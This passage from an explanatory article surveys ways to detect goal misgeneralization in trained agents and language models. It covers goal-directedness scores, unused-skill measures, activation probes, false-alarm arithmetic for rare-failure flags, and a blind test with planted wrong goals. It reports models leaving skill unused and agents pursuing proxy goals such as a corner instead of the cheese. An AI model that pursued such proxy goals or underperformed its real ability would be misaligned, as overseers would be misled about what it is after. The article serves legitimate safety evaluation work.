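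$$\text{MEG}(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi'(a_t\mid s_t)-\log\tfrac{1}{|A|}\Big].$$

In their example, a mouse makes one move, left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. If the mouse moves toward the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction is also 80%. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a random guess, so the score is 0.19. The same calculation for other mice and for a second goal, being on the left, gives:

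| Mouse | Score for the cheese | Score for the left side |
|---|---|---|
| Always moves toward the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Moves toward the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Always moves left | 0 | 0.69 |
| Picks a side at random | 0 | 0 |

The mice in the last two rows find the cheese equally often, so both have a regret of 0.5, but their scores differ. However, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for the cheese, because the score doesn't depend on whether the mouse seeks the cheese or avoids it.

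When the goal is unknown, a program can search a large family of reward functions for the one with the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff. As they made the agents' moves more random, the scores fell toward 0, as they should. But the result depends on which quantities the search considers. If it considers the agent's own actions, any policy without randomness looks perfectly goal-directed. The search also cannot identify the corner as the mouse's goal unless it includes the mouse's position. Even with the right quantities, it can miss the best explanation, so a low score does not prove that an agent has no goal.

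If the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that always moves left scores 0.69 for both goals. The search therefore requires levels that distinguish the two goals, just as the regret does.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. In a maze without cheese, every behavior is equally good for getting cheese. A goal can also always be described more finely, for example as getting this piece of cheese rather than any piece, or getting it now rather than later. Similarly, in CoinRun, "go right" and "go to the wall" fitted the agent equally well until Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. Such ambiguity is less serious for a safety check, because two descriptions that predict the same actions in every level the agent will face also predict the same losses.

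### Skill that an agent has and does not use

A different approach is to measure what the agent can do, and then check whether it does it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's return with the return it would get by making full use of its own skills:

$$\text{GD}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}.$$

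In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of up to five blocks. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but the measurements are noisy. Everitt and colleagues first tested how accurately the model estimates the height of a single block when that is its only task. They then simulated which towers it would build with estimates that accurate.

In a made-up example, random pairs of blocks average 15 cm and the best pairs average 17.5 cm. The model measures well enough to average 17.3 cm, but it averages 16.5 cm. Its score is 1.5/2.3, or about 0.65. The model could have avoided 0.8 cm of its 1.0 cm regret, and the other 0.2 cm was beyond its measuring skill.

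The eight models in the study, all from early 2025 or before, took fewer measurements per block in the larger tasks than when measuring was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then took only one measurement. Telling a model to "really go for it" closed only part of the gap. On another task, which also involved building the towers despite distractions, no model did perfectly, but two scored very high, so most of those two models' regret on that task came from a lack of skill.

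A low score shows that the model left some of its skill unused, but not what it pursued instead. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with careful measuring. The method also needs a task that can be split into parts and assumes that a model uses its skill at least as fully on a part as on the whole.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested whether an open OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, was drawn to a useless object. The model moved through grid mazes that contained a key but no door. It reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so its regret was close to 0. Yet it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were toward the key. Such an attraction barely affects regret when the detours are short, but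 it could cause high regret in a maze where the key is far out of the way.

Arghal and colleagues also trained small networks to read the model's internal activations. They recovered a map of the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and the model's moves broadly fitted it. Such a map could help when behavior alone doesn't show the cause of a mistake. For example, a mouse may run to the corner because it wants to be there, or because it wants the cheese and expects to find it there. If its internal map puts the cheese in the corner, the mistake is in its map rather than in its goal.

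Some policies, unlike those of large neural networks, are simple enough to read directly. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trained agents whose policies are decision trees, or chains of if-then rules, and used one to detect goal misgeneralization in a small grid world. If no rule in a mouse's tree refers to the position of the cheese, the mouse cannot be looking for it.

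### Predicting the goal from the training

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that we often can't predict what an agent will do in a new situation from its past behavior, even if the agent is competent and always does what it believes is best. In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, and hidden traits of the patients affect both their blood pressure and the outcome. A new drug then sets everyone's blood pressure to the same level. Two different internal models of the world match everything the system has done so far, but they favor opposite treatments once the drug is in use.

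By their theorem, we can be sure the system will not choose treatment B over treatment A if two shares add up to more than 1. One is the share of A's patients who had the new blood pressure level anyway and did well. The other is the share of B's patients who had that level and did badly. In the example the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6, so the theorem does not rule out B. Only 40% of patients had that level, so the sum could never have exceeded 0.8. The rarer a situation was in the past, the less we can conclude from past behavior, and distinguishing levels are rare almost by definition.

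Brown and Young's study of goal generalization, published in May 2026, starts from the agent's training history instead. After training their first 108 agents, they trained more with distracting objects in the mazes, for a total of 298. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair. To check whether an agent's choices were consistent, they scored each object for each agent, with a larger difference in scores meaning a stronger preference. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in about 90% of the pairs they had held back, even though nothing in the training required the choices to be consistent.

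They then predicted the preferences from the training alone. In their model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal as a whole reaches a fixed value. In a simplified version, let this value be 4 and let all features learn equally fast:

| Feature | After training on a red cross | After further training on a red ring |
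|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 3 |
| Cross | 2 | 2 |
| Ring | 0 | 1 |

The red ring starts the second stage with a value of 2 because it is red, so its two features share the missing 2 points. In the end, a red cross is worth 5 and a red ring 4, so the agent would choose the cross about 73% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only the ring.

The full model lets some features learn faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. It has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents. After Brown and Young fitted it to agents with one stage of training, it also predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the order effect in the table is real but explains little of the overall variation. All the agents used the same kind of network in the same kind of maze, with one training run each. In a safety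 check, one would mainly use such a model to find candidate goals, which one can then test with the two regrets.

### What a flag is worth when failures are rare

Suppose a program screens 100,000 levels for an agent that runs to the corner, and only 100 of the levels distinguish the corner from the cheese. The program flags 60% of these 100 levels and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. That gives 60 correct flags and 4,995 false alarms, so only about 1.2% of the 5,055 flags are correct.

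Catching every distinguishing level would raise this only to 2.0%. False alarms matter far more. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to 0.06%. The result also depends heavily on how common distinguishing levels are:

| Share of distinguishing levels | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57% |
| 1% | 11% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.12% |

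A test in which half of the levels are distinguishing would make the same flag look excellent, with 92% of its flags correct.

Such a flag can still save work. To have a 95% chance of finding a distinguishing level, a person would have to check about 3,000 random levels but only about 250 flagged ones. A single distinguishing level, with high true regret and low proxy regret, is strong evidence about the agent. A program could apply a second check to the flagged levels. If the second check keeps 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the false alarms, 54 correct flags and about 250 false alarms remain, so about 18% are right. This works only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag impossible mazes, those false alarms will remain.

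### A test with planted wrong goals

Measuring a flag's miss rate requires trying it on agents whose goals are known. The test below checks whether a score can pick out a wrong goal, whereas comparing the score against solved levels only checks whether it follows regret.

1. Train agents with known wrong goals. Some should get their reward for the proxy goal itself, such as reaching the corner. Others should get the correct reward in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the corner, because a goal that arises by accident may be harder to detect.

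2. Train two comparison groups. One pursues the true goal. The other pursues it badly, because training stopped early or because a share of its moves is random. Adjust this group until its average regret equals that of the agents with wrong goals. If the flag goes off equally often for both, it detects regret and says nothing about goals.

3. Confirm the goals with a solver. Calculate both regrets in levels where the agent can reach the corner and the cheese but does not have time for both, and compare the results with those of a random agent.

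4. Choose the threshold on one set of agents and measure misses and false alarms on another. Report impossible levels separately. Use many agents, because even if the flag catches all of 20 planted goals, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

5. Vary how rare the distinguishing levels are, from 10% down to 0.001%, the range that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used in training. Train new agents for each share, since the critic's mistakes also depend on what it has seen.

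6. Repeat the scoring with critics from different stages, because a critic's errors shrink as it trains on the test mazes. Report the miss rate for each stage, since an average over all of them may describe none.

7. Let one team plant the goals and another run the flag without knowing what they are. Otherwise the people who design the flag will tend to look for the corner.

### When the reward itself is wrong

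Like regret-based training, all of these procedures depend on a reward function that is correct in the rare levels they flag. Suppose some of the cheese is poisoned, but the reward function gives 1 for eating any cheese. A mouse then has a regret of 1 if it refuses the poisoned cheese and 0 if it eats it. A solver would make these figures more exact, but they would still be based on the wrong reward. A person who reviews a flagged level should therefore decide what the agent ought to do there before looking at what it did.

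It is not always obvious whether an agent has the wrong goal. The agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, which was wrong if it was supposed to find lines but right if it was supposed to find yellow things. Every object that earned a reward in training was both yellow and a line, so the training reward fits both goals, and only the people who set the task can say which one they meant.
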